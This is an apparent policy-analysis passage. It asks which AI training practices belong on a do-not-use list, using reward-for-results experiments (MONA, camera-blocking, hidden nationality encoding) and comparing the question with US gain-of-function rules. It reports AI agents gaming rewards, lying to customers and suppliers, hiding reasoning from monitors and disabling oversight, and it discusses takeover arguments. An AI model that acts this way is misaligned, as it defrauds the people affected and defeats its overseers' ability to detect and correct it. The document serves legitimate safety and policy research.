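A milder problem affected real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In its account, OpenAI listed several changes that might have combined to cause the flattery, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Because OpenAI made these changes together, we can't tell from the episode how much the ratings contributed.

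The kind of harm in the charger shop therefore doesn't require money. If a limit mentioned only profit, a developer could still reward the same agent for good reviews, and the agent would have much the same incentive to lie.

### The case for rewarding results

If money isn't the dangerous part, rewarding results might be, though some prominent researchers want developers to do much more of it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that AI developers have used up most sources of high-quality human data, or soon will, and that a model that learns only from people can't go far beyond what people know. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated another 100 million through trial and error with a proof-checking system,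 and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

They object to human reviewers for the same reason. If an expert scores an action before anyone has seen its consequences, the agent can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. They prefer "grounded rewards", which measure what actually happens. For example, a recipe assistant should learn more from someone who has eaten the cake and can say whether it was tasty than from an expert's opinion of the recipe. Their list of possible measurements includes exam results, energy consumption, sales, likes, income and profit, so the reward that Cotra's machine-learning contacts dismissed as obviously unwise is one option among many.

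Silver and Sutton do not recommend training on profit alone, however. They accept that an agent rewarded on a single fixed measurement doesn't seem steerable. They propose that a neural network choose and combine measurements to suit the user's goal, so that "improve my fitness" might become some function of heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's feedback would then adjust that network. They argue that if an agent started turning everything into paperclips, people would show concern, and the reward would change before the agent had gone too far. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent acts on its own for a long time.

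Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably come from agents of this kind, but thinks the proposed reward would fail. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward depends on a Spanish exam, bribing the examiner works as well as teaching the user Spanish. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to manipulate or coerce the user. Byrnes suspects that every measurement on the list has a problem like this. If so, a clever system for choosing among them doesn't help.

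His Spanish example also shows why an agent might still seek money even if it isn't rewarded for making it. Given five years to raise an exam score, a sufficiently capable agent might earn or steal as much as possible, because it could spend the money on both tutors and bribes.

### When results are a safe reward

Byrnes's examples do not show that every reward for results is dangerous. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, top players thought Move 37 in the second game was a blunder, but later recognised it as brilliant. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that the strange move was good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. Winning is exactly what the developers wanted. The same is roughly true of AlphaProof, since a formal proof that passes the checker is valid.

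By contrast, a surprising strategy that raises a bank balance could be a clever idea or a fraud that nobody has found yet, and the balance would look the same. So a result is dangerous to use as a reward when the agent can improve it in ways its overseers would reject but can't see. By that standard, the sorting task with three short lists also has a poor reward, but the consequences are small and the developer can fix it by adding more tests.

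Better measurement helps, but it may not be enough. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen imagines a magic box that always correctly displays how good the world is, as a number between zero and one. The agent's computer still has to read the number, perhaps with a camera pointed at the screen. Throughout training, the camera's reading is high when the world is good, so the agent could learn to pursue either a high reading or a good world. If it learns to pursue the reading, tampering with the camera is an easier way to get a high reward than improving the world.

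The interviewers wondered about replacing the box with figures for the whole economy. Cohen thought this would probably be strictly worse, because people care about more than economic output. A shop's bank balance leaves out even more of what people care about, and if the reward comes from a ledger that the agent maintains, the camera problem applies too.

### Rewarding plans instead

Cotra told 80,000 Hours about an alternative, process-based reward, which scores an agent's plans instead of its results. In the charger shop, a manager would score the prices and suppliers the agent proposed for the coming week, so a fraud the manager didn't notice wouldn't increase the agent's reward.

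Suppose the agent has noticed that sales of one charger rise whenever a certain rival runs short of stock, and proposes a price increase without being able to explain the pattern. The manager turns it down and the shop loses money. Cotra accepted this kind of loss, while Silver and Sutton object to it when they write about a ceiling on performance. All three mostly agree about what the developer would give up, but they disagree about whether it is worth giving up.

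Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it. The method, called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, where "myopic" means short-sighted), is meant to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, such as weakening a check and later exploiting it.

Write r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on for the rewards after each step. In ordinary RL, training adjusts the agent's first action to increase

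r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An action that earns nothing immediately can still become more likely if it leads to larger rewards later. MONA adjusts the first action to increase only

r₁ + a₁,

where a₁ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what actually happens next. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

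Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in the first week the charger shop's agent can replace the sales ledger with one that nobody can compare with the bank records. The replacement earns nothing by itself, but in the fourth week it lets the agent report earnings of 140 instead of 100. If γ is 1, ordinary RL credits the replacement with the extra 40, so the agent becomes more likely to replace the ledger. Under MONA, the extra 40 never affects the training of the first week's decision. The manager sees only a proposal to replace a working ledger, and presumably gives it a low score.

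But if the old ledger already lets the agent record invented sales, and the fourth week's reward counts them, then the fraud takes a single step and MONA would reinforce it just as ordinary RL does.

### What the MONA experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three settings, giving both methods the same supervision. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem, wrote tests for it, and wrote code to pass those tests. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. With ordinary RL, Gemini learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its code passed them but often failed to solve the problem. With MONA, Gemini got a lower reward in training but did better on high-quality tests that it was never shown, so a developer who compared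 only the rewards would have picked the worse model.

In the second setting, the model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based on the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor read the rewritten text and penalised any mention of nationality.

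With ordinary RL, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and the monitor detected almost nothing. The model had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the text. When Farquhar and colleagues changed a Welsh applicant to an English one and kept the finances the same, the rewritten text described them more negatively. With MONA, changing the nationality made little difference to the decisions.

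They then changed where the approval came from. They had a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and used the result to score the first step. The training was still short-sighted, but the approval now depended on what happened afterwards, and the model went back to encoding nationality in its summaries. So in this setting, short-sighted training wasn't enough by itself, and the approval also had to be independent of results.

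This is the best evidence available on the ingredients, because Farquhar and colleagues changed one thing and kept the rest the same. But the tasks were artificial, and they designed them to invite this kind of cheating. The language models took only two steps, and the instructions in the programming task described Gemini as a bad programmer so that training would have room to improve it. Running a shop for a month takes far more steps, and nobody has shown that a human manager could give useful approval for all of them.

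MONA has drawbacks too. Farquhar and colleagues write that AlphaGo's famous move would be difficult or impossible to achieve with it, and in January 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time because they thought better monitoring would be enough. Byrnes considers it too limiting, because he thinks an AI probably needs long-term goals to become generally capable. He also noticed that Silver's colleagues at DeepMind were warning about effective strategies that people don't understand, while Silver was describing such strategies as the main benefit of his approach.

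### Shorter episodes

One possible fix is to keep the bank balance as the reward but make the episode shorter than a month. Rohin Shah, who leads work on alignment and safety at Google DeepMind and co-authored MONA, told 80,000 Hours why episode length matters. He accepts Cotra's point that developers might easily train models to deceive people by accident, but he expects them to use episodes of a week or a month at most, not a year. A model trained on week-long episodes would most likely learn to cheat in whatever way gets a high score by the end of the week, while an AI that wants to take over the world needs a goal that extends much further than that.

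Shah thinks deception learned on short tasks could turn into long-term scheming. He finds this plausible enough to spend his career on, but he wouldn't predict it by default.

The month-long episode in the charger shop is at the upper end of his range. If he is right, the developer should expect an agent that lies to improve this month's balance and doesn't care about next year's. That would make a takeover less likely but wouldn't reduce the fraud. Shortening the episode further wouldn't remove the fraud either, because the models in the booking experiment lied within two steps and the sales pitches in El and Zou's experiment were single messages.

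Longer episodes make other kinds of cheating possible. In MONA's third setting, an agent on a small grid earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. An agent that considered only the next reward and a good overseer's approval pushed in one box, as intended. As Farquhar and colleagues trained the agent to consider rewards further ahead, it learned to block the camera.

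Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and found them not much more harmful than short ones. They attribute this to unstable training and expect long conversations to become more of a problem as methods improve. They may be right, but for language models, the evidence that longer episodes are worse is still weak.

Shah's argument also assumes that developers will choose not to have agents learn from continuous experience over months or years, which is what Silver and Sutton want. Even short episodes can train an agent to pursue long-term results. Suppose the shop's reward at the end of each month were an estimate of what the business would sell for. The estimate would include next year's expected profits, so an agent could raise it by, for example, locking customers into bad contracts.

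In *Science* in 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed barring developers from building sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods. Requiring capability as well as long-term planning makes sense because a chess program can plan many moves ahead and is harmless. The proposal is aimed at the most serious danger, an agent that people can't control. It would not cover the small models that lied about flight bookings, and whether it covered the charger shop would depend on whether a month counts as long.

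### How capability changes the danger

The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues trained on profit learned to keep prices high. But they could only set prices, so they couldn't lie about a safety certificate or find out when the auditors were coming. Anyone who looked at the prices could see the harm, and whoever ran the programs could have switched them off.

Even weak programs can cheat. The agent that blocked the camera was far simpler than a language model, with a table of values for the possible positions on its grid. It still disabled the camera meant to monitor it, because the designers had put that option within a few moves. A more capable agent can find flaws that are harder to reach, including ones the developer doesn't know about. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to make a profit using a computer, which discovers that it can open email accounts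 and send ransomware.

Capability also affects whether the developer can repair the damage. According to Byrnes, developers currently train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like it, change the reward or the environment, and try again. He expects this loop to keep working for quite a while, and to make a lot of money. It stops working when an agent plans well enough to anticipate the developer's interference and treat it as an obstacle. The agent would then hide what it was doing until nobody could switch it off. He thinks the change would be fairly sudden.

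Shah is more hopeful. He told 80,000 Hours that researchers will be able to first study many of the underlying problems, such as the difficulty of overseeing a model, in weaker systems. He agrees that any solutions would still have to work on a model that is waiting until it is powerful enough to misbehave. Nobody has tested either prediction on a model that powerful.

Some early evidence bears on the loop itself. In a comment below his essay, Byrnes called the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model a minor problem that the big companies would correct very soon without any new ideas. More than a year later, several of the leading models running simulated vending machines were still lying to suppliers. Lying while bargaining is a different fault from o3's, and the companies may not have tried hard to fix it. Still, the repairs seem less thorough than he expected, even though, as far as anyone knows,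 these models aren't planning around them.

The agent's earlier training may matter as much as its capability. Byrnes thinks people can mostly take the good behaviour of today's language models at face value, because they learned it from human writing. He expects an agent that learned almost everything from rewards to be ruthless by default. On this view, a developer who adds a little earnings training to a well-behaved language model takes much less risk than one who trains an agent on earnings from the start. But experiments by Williams and colleagues make that hard to rely on, because a few rounds of rewards undid their model's existing safety training in cases where safe behaviour would have won less approval.

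A developer can't simply remove capability from the recipe, because the goal is to make a capable agent. Capability is more useful for deciding which agents a limit should apply to.

### One ingredient or a combination

The core danger is rewarding an agent for measured results when it can improve the measurement in ways its overseers would reject but don't see. This is enough to make small models dishonest in episodes of one or two steps. In longer episodes, the agent can also weaken a check now and profit from it later. Greater capability gives the agent more ways to cheat and makes the cheating harder for the developer to undo. A takeover would probably require both long-term goals and great capability, and the case for that still rests on argument.

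Money contributes least to the danger, since the recipe would still be dangerous with approval as the reward. Money is still a useful warning sign, because a bank balance always leaves out costs that fall on other people, and a developer would almost certainly notice that it was using one as a reward.

A developer can make the recipe safer by changing only some of its parts. It can choose a measurement that is hard to cheat, as AlphaProof's developers did, but this is possible for only some kinds of work, and running a shop isn't one of them. It can also reward plans instead of results. Shortening the episode helps against schemes that need time, but much less against a simple lie.

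The table compares the recipes. No experiment has yet covered the full combination in the first row.

| Recipe | Money as reward | Reward for results | Length | Broadly capable agent | Evidence of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger shop run for profit | Yes | Yes | A month | Yes | Indirect: vending tests without training, and the experiments below |
| Simple pricing programs | Yes | Yes | Many rounds | No | Strong for high prices, in simulation; they had no means of lying |
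| Sales pitches trained on customers' choices | Sales, not profit | Yes | One message | Small language models | Direct, but the increase in false claims was small |
| Training on user approval (Williams and colleagues) | No | Yes, as ratings | One or two steps | Small language models | Strong in simulation, with users designed to be exploitable |
| Loan decisions with ordinary RL (Farquhar and colleagues) | No | Yes | Two steps | Moderately | Strong, in an artificial task |
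| Loan decisions with MONA | No | Only for the current step | Two steps, trained separately | Moderately | Hidden use of nationality did not appear; cheating in a single step remains possible |
| MONA with approval based on results | No | Yes, through the approval | Two steps, trained separately | Moderately | Hidden use of nationality returned |
| Boxes and a camera | No | Yes | Several steps | No | Strong, in a toy setting; cheating appeared as training looked further ahead |
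| Go and formal proofs | No | Yes, with an exact measure | A game or a proof | Only at one task | Little, because a high score is what the developer wants |
| Years of learning from real-world measurements | Possibly | Yes | Months or years | Yes | Argument only, from Byrnes |

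## The criteria an entry on the list should meet

Knowing which part of the earnings recipe does the harm is not enough to write a good ban on it. Developers must also be able to tell whether the ban covers a run they are planning, and they need some other way to do the work. The seven criteria below are this reference's own, assembled from US policy on dangerous pathogen research, legal theory and AI safety research. An entry on the list should:

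1. describe what the developer does, so that the developer can apply it before the run;
2. rest on a mechanism of harm and evidence for it;
3. leave ordinary practice alone;
4. have a substitute at a known cost;
5. make a breach detectable, by the developer first of all;
6. state an exception for contained research;
7. include a capability threshold and a review date.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines shares some of these criteria. In September 2025, it asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that are clear and verifiable and that address universally unacceptable risks. Its examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission, concern the use or behaviour of finished systems rather than which rewards a developer should avoid in training.

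### Seven experiments of concern

Biologists have been trying to name dangerous practices for more than twenty years. The US National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) lists seven types of "experiments of concern", which include making an infectious agent more lethal and making vaccines useless. The council proposed requiring approval for these experiments, not a ban. Approval would have come from biosafety committees, which about 400 US institutions already had. The council preferred closer communication between scientists and government over identifying and prohibiting areas of research.

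Later policies used similar lists of experiments but kept changing which microbes they covered and what happened to the research. *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) traces the changes up to 2025. The last row of the table describes the policy that the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July.

| Year | Microbes and toxins covered | Research covered | Consequence |
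|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 named ones | Seven harmful outcomes that a scientist could reasonably anticipate | Oversight |
| 2017 | Those likely to spread widely among people and make them seriously ill | Making them more transmissible or more virulent | Further oversight |
| 2024 | More than 100 named ones, plus possible causes of a pandemic | Nine harmful outcomes, or greater pandemic potential | Oversight, but the policy never took effect |
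| 2026 | Any | Seven harmful outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious | No federal funding |

Under the 2026 policy, research is dangerous if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes are a more harmful agent, weakened immunity or vaccines, resistance to treatment or detection, greater stability or spread, a change in the species or tissues the agent infects, a more susceptible population, and the return of an extinct agent. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) notes that most of these outcomes were already in the 2004 report. The government may still fund research that could only "potentially" have such an outcome, after an independent panel confirms that the research doesn't meet the definition.

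*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the health department's preparedness office, ASPR, says the policy turns several "complex and subjective policies" into "a single, clear standard". Scientists are less sure that the policy is clear. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, gave the 2024 policy an A minus and called it much clearer than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, The New York Times, 2024). But *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes him as saying that the ways officials might implement the new policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, experts made a similar complaint in May 2025 about the executive order behind the new policy.

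Much depends on guidance that agencies had to write afterwards. Baer (2026), in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, calculated deadlines of 18 October 2026 for setting up the panel, 17 November for the guidance, and 16 January 2027 for review committees at research institutions. Among the open questions, she listed the line between "dangerous" and "potentially dangerous", which decides whether a project loses its funding or goes to a panel.

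### When a rule is cheaper than a standard

The 2012 list of 15 agents worked largely as a rule, because a scientist could look up whether an agent was on it. The 2026 policy is closer to what lawyers call a standard, which requires judgement in each case. The government describes the change as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach.

The usual analysis of this choice comes from Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow. His *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. With a rule, lawmakers do that work before people act. With a standard, a court or official does it afterwards, so anyone who wants to comply has to guess the answer. Rules therefore take more work to write but less to follow and enforce.

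Which is cheaper depends mainly on how often the same situation comes up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts need 1,000 hours to write a rule about a certain kind of reward, but only 100 hours to write a standard. Checking a planned training run takes 5 hours under the rule. Under the standard it takes 50, because the developer has to assess the risk from scratch. After n runs, the total hours are

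rule: 1,000 + 5n

standard: 100 + 50n

The totals are equal at n = 20. The rule saves a great deal of work if developers plan hundreds of similar runs, but the standard takes less work if recipes change so quickly that the rule is obsolete after ten. So rules are most useful for ingredients that many recipes share and that change slowly, such as what the reward measures.

Kaplow also argues that people who can easily find out what a law requires are more likely to act on it. This matters for a voluntary list, since a developer in a hurry is unlikely to spend 50 hours finding out whether it should stop a practice. However, a rule fixed in advance will forbid some harmless conduct and permit some harmful conduct.

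Kaplow treats whether a law is a rule or a standard as a separate question from how simple it is. A rule can have many detailed conditions, and "take reasonable care" is a very short standard. Developers can therefore know in advance what an entry prohibits even if it has an exception and a threshold.

Wain-Hobson welcomes the 2026 policy's review of borderline research because no number of lists can cover everything that biologists might do. He's right, and lists of AI training practices have the same limit. But developers can combine firm rules for the few practices that people can describe well with a general duty of care for the rest. The criteria below are for the firm rules.

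### Describing what the developer does

An entry should describe a choice that someone makes before the training run, such as what the reward measures or what the grader reads. "Do not train a model that deceives people" is a reasonable aim, but a developer can't check a plan against it, because whether the model deceives people can be found out only after training, if at all.

In 2023, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked companies to pause training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. In *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Shah sympathised with the letter but asked "who even knows" what that phrase meant. He said a limit on compute would be at least a little clearer, but it would be a real target only if people knew how much GPT-4 had used, and he wasn't sure they did. Wiblin had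 assumed that the letter proposed a limit on compute, though the sentence calling for the pause doesn't mention compute. If a well-informed reader can mistake one limit for another, developers with money at stake will disagree about what they signed.

The 2026 biology policy has a similar problem with the word "achieves". Scientists know what they are seeking and can estimate a risk, but they learn what an experiment achieves by doing it. The government accounts for this by requiring them to stop immediately if their work may meet the definition, and to report it within 24 hours. That is sensible, but a dangerous microbe may already exist by then. It is often impossible to predict the danger anyway. For example, Godbold and colleagues point out that scientists can't currently tell from the genome of a new bat coronavirus whether it could cause a pandemic.

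When nobody can classify an experiment beforehand, officials tend to review it after it has made the news. After an experiment in Boston, Gillum and Vogel (2022) complained in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that this happens every few years and that the government scrambles to respond each time.

### A mechanism of harm and evidence for it

Anyone proposing an entry should explain step by step how the practice causes harm, and cite at least one experiment in which changing the practice changed the model's behaviour. Otherwise the list may fill up with practices that only sound harmful.

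"Gain of function", the usual name for research that makes pathogens more dangerous, is misleading because it also covers any genetic change that gives an organism a new function. Godbold and colleagues found 20,099 papers with the term in the title or abstract, and more than 73% of them were about mutations in mostly human genes, with no microbe involved. Only 145 appeared to concern dangerous research, and 59 of those were reviews or commentary. Of the 86 that described experiments, 47 were about drug resistance. They judged that only 15 of the other 39 involved dangerous gain of function.

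A ban on everything called "gain of function" would therefore have stopped a lot of research on cancer and the nervous system. It would also have missed much of the research it was meant to stop. Godbold and colleagues collected 62 papers in which scientists moved a gene linked to disease into a different microbe and found that the microbe gained a harmful ability. Only a dozen of these papers used the term in the title or abstract.

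Knowing the mechanism also helps to clear research that sounds more dangerous than it is. Biologists often take a gene that helps a pathogen stick to cells and put it into a harmless bacterium. Godbold and colleagues know of no case in which a gene with only this function made the new bacterium harmful, so they don't count such experiments as dangerous.

A single incident, such as OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o, is too little evidence for an entry because it may have several causes. The MONA experiments are closer to what an entry needs, because Farquhar and colleagues changed only one ingredient at a time. Full scientific agreement is too much to require, since Ziosi and colleagues describe a notable lack of stable consensus on frontier AI, which they attribute to the pace of change.

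### Leaving ordinary practice alone

*COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* (2021) gives an extreme example of a definition that is too broad. Even growing cells in a dish gives them an opportunity to mutate and gain some function, so the term "gain of function" applies to most of microbiology. Most scientists couldn't stop all of this work, so they would have to ignore a ban on it or constantly ask for exemptions.

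A vague ban can also deter careful people from work it was never meant to cover. Godbold and colleagues think scientists are probably hesitating to submit important proposals because they don't know how officials will apply the definition. Reardon quotes the immunologist Gigi Gronvall, who believes the 2026 policy is intended to discourage all research on infectious disease. The government denies wanting to impede basic research, but a scientist deciding whether to spend months on a proposal still has to consider how a reviewer might read the definition.

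Drafters could test an entry against a developer's last hundred training runs. If it would have forbidden sixty that hardly anyone worries about, the wording is too broad. A ban on all outcome-based reward would fail this test.

Narrow wording leaves loopholes. Under the 2012 oversight rules, a scientist could have avoided review by doing the same experiment on a microbe that was not one of the fifteen listed. Some loopholes are tolerable on a list of practices to avoid, because developers still have a general duty of care and the list's maintainers can add entries. Adding an entry is easier than regaining developers' trust after banning half of what they do.

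### A substitute at a known cost

Cotra's contacts favoured safer training when it required little sacrifice, so a list is more likely to be accepted if each entry includes an alternative and a rough estimate of what developers would sacrifice by using it.

The cost also determines how strong the evidence has to be. Suppose a practice has a probability p of causing harm of size H, and avoiding it costs C. Avoiding the practice is worthwhile if

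p × H > C.

If the harm (H) is 1,000 and the loss from switching to a substitute (C) is 10, a 1% chance of harm (p) is roughly enough to justify a ban. If C is 300, p has to be about 30%. Researchers who disagree about p can therefore still agree on a ban when C is small. When nobody knows C, they can't tell how much evidence would be enough.

Some of the opposition to the 2026 biology policy comes from people who doubt that a substitute exists. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology expects that shutting down such broadly defined research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather spend money on facilities and training to make the research safe.

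The government has partly accepted this objection. It says the policy doesn't prohibit the development of essential vaccines and treatments, and adds in a footnote that the benefits of research contributing to them "should be weighed" against the possible harm. This seems reasonable for medicine, but it brings case-by-case judgement back into a ban. Drafters of an AI list can more easily avoid this by starting with practices that developers can replace.

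### Detecting a breach

Under the 2026 policy, the lead scientist checks first and must state in writing, before applying for federal money, whether their research is dangerous, potentially dangerous, or neither. The independent panel may audit up to 25% of the answers of "neither". A scientist who deliberately gives a false answer can lose up to five years of federal funding.

The audits and penalties may deter liars, but they don't help an honest scientist who can't tell a "substantial risk" from an outcome that could "potentially" happen. The government defines potential as a likelihood that relevant experts would consider non-trivial, which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Two experts could easily disagree about which likelihoods are non-trivial, and an auditor would have no clear way to decide which of them had broken the policy.

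Software computes the reward in a training run, so an AI developer can search the code and settings for forbidden inputs before every run. This check is necessary because a developer can break a limit by accident, as OpenAI's mistake with its graders showed.

Entries about motives would be much harder to check. "Do not train a model in order to manipulate customers" would not cover a developer that wanted only higher sales and ended up with a model that also manipulates customers. Checking is harder for outsiders than for the developer, since they usually can't see the code. But giving them access won't help much if the developer itself can't recognise a breach.

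### An exception for contained research

Some safety research requires the practice that an entry forbids. Researchers sometimes deliberately give a model a flaw, in containment, to study it, and they call such a model a model organism. For example, to learn whether training for earnings produces hidden fraud, researchers have to train a model for earnings.

A list with no exception for safety research would stop some safety researchers along with everyone else. Shah raised this problem as an argument against the 2023 pause, although he favoured a worldwide slowdown if anyone could enforce it. He said some safety researchers need the most capable models available, partly because such models are better at criticising one another's work. Researchers might also try to make one of their most powerful systems misaligned in a simulated world so that they have an example to study.

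An unqualified exception for research would be too broad, because a developer can describe almost any training run as research. The exception should require isolated machines, simulated customers and money, no release of the trained model, and a written purpose that someone outside the research team approves before the run.

The boundary is simpler in biology. The 2026 policy does not cover purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on a government list of concern is involved. It applies once somebody proposes to make the agent in a laboratory. AI has no equivalent laboratory step, because the dangerous object is itself software. An AI model organism that can write and run programs needs containment as soon as its training begins, so the exception has to cover the training run as well as what happens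 to the model afterwards.

### A capability threshold and a review date

A threshold keeps an entry from covering thousands of programs that cannot lie, such as simple pricing programs. The developer must be able to measure it before the run, or the entry could not be used in advance. If training starts from an existing model, the developer can test that model first.

Compute is easier to measure than ability, but the ability that a given amount of compute produces changes over time. Shah considered compute a good proxy for ability during a six-month pause. Over five years, he said, researchers would find more efficient training methods, so the permitted amount might have to shrink. If efficiency doubled every year, for example, developers could train an equally capable model after five years with 1/32 of the compute. A threshold that nobody had updated would then allow far more capable models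 than intended.

So every entry needs a review date. The 2026 biology policy requires a review at least every four years, which would be much too infrequent for a compute-based limit if efficiency improved at anything like that rate.

The date alone doesn't ensure an orderly revision. US institutions had prepared plans for the 2024 biology policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The White House ordered its replacement on 5 May. Two days later, Reason (2025) reports, the National Institutes of Health said it wouldn't consider new grants for research that met the new definition. The permanent policy came more than fourteen months after the order, and the government still kept potentially dangerous research suspended until agencies had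 issued their guidance and set up the reviews.

An entry should say what happens if its review is late. Keeping the old wording is probably best for a narrow ban with an easy substitute. For a broad ban that holds up useful research, it may be better to let the entry expire, so that people who want to keep it have a reason to finish the review.

### How the earnings recipe scores

The scores in the table are for the ban as Cotra's contacts would word it: don't train a capable agent by rewarding it only for the money it makes.

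| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Describes what the developer does | Met | The developer chooses the reward before the run |
| Mechanism and evidence | Partly met | The mechanism is clear, but the evidence from language models is indirect |
| Leaves ordinary practice alone | Partly met | It doesn't affect training on coding tests, but without a clear threshold it might cover pricing software |
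| Substitute at a known cost | Partly met | A manager can score the agent's plans, but nobody has measured the cost for a whole business |
| Detectable breach | Met | The developer can check what the reward program reads |
| Exception for contained research | Not met | The usual wording has none |
| Capability threshold and review date | Not met | "Capable" has no agreed measure, and there is no date |

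The ban on training purely for earnings scores fairly well for a phrase that came up in conversation. It does well on the two criteria that determine whether a developer can follow it at all. It lacks an exception and a review date, but someone could add both in an afternoon. The threshold would take longer, because people would have to agree on a test of whether a model can run a business well enough to cheat at it.

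The ban also targets the wrong feature of the training, since a developer could reward good reviews instead of profit and get much the same fraud. The mechanism criterion is therefore only "partly met", even though the mechanism is well understood. Naming the mechanism itself would close the gap, but "any result that the agent can improve in ways its overseers would reject but don't see" requires a judgement about each case. That would make the ban a standard, and it would score worse on the other criteria.

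A better-drafted entry would still lack the missing evidence and the cost of the substitute. To get them, researchers would have to run the simulated charger shop twice, once with the bank balance as the reward and once with a manager scoring the plans, and compare the fraud and the profits.

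## Training on the signals used to monitor a model

Rewarding a model according to what its monitors find is another candidate for the list, and there is better evidence for banning it than for banning training for earnings. Some researchers already say that a developer should never reward a model this way.

In March 2025, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training on the signals used to monitor a model *The Most Forbidden Technique*. A model produces an output, X, by some method, M, and people analyse the method with a technique, T, to learn what the model is doing. He says developers should train only on X, never on M or T. For a model that reasons in text, X is its answer or its actions, M includes the chain of thought, and T might be a monitor that reads it. Developers use T to detect misbehaviour. If they train on it, he argues, the model learns to defeat it, and they can no longer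 see the model's reasoning where they most need to.

Suppose the agent in the charger shop sells batteries slightly weaker than advertised, and writes in its chain of thought that no customer will test them. In the earlier invented figures, this fraud earned an average of 128 a month and honest trading earned 100. The developer now subtracts 50 whenever a monitor finds such a thought. Fraud with a written plan then earns only 78, so training removes it, but fraud without one still earns 128 because the penalty applies only to the thought. Training may still make the model honest at first, since it may find it easier to stop cheating than to cheat without writing about it. Mowshowitz thinks models usually do become honest first, and then learn to cheat without writing about it as training continues.

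In the 2025 paper that prompted Mowshowitz's post, OpenAI researchers found that penalizing a model's suspicious thoughts helped at first, but that with more training the model kept cheating and the monitor stopped detecting it. They recommended against applying "strong optimization pressure directly" to the chains of thought of frontier reasoning models. This rule is narrower than Mowshowitz's because it covers only strong, direct pressure on the most advanced models, and only until someone finds a way to train on reasoning without this drawback.

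### What researchers asked developers to do

Four months later, Tomek Korbak of the UK AI Security Institute and 40 colleagues, many of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They give two reasons why reading a model's reasoning can work. First, today's models need to write down their intermediate steps to solve sufficiently hard problems, so at least some of their reasoning must appear in the text. Second, they often write down their steps on easier problems too, even though they don't need to. The second reason is less dependable, because it is easier to train a model to stop writing down steps it doesn't need.

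Korbak and colleagues asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety documents released with new models), and consider the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model. If a model's reasoning became harder to monitor during training, for example, its developer might go back to an earlier version. The researchers didn't ask for a ban, and they thought developers might reasonably supervise the reasoning itself if this made a model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor. They warned that a firm commitment to protect the chain of thought in its current form could rule out better safety methods.

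OpenAI has since done part of what they asked. It released its monitorability tests for other developers to use and added results to the system cards of o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that, on average, RL at the current scale didn't seem to make models meaningfully harder to monitor, but monitorability fell on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning.

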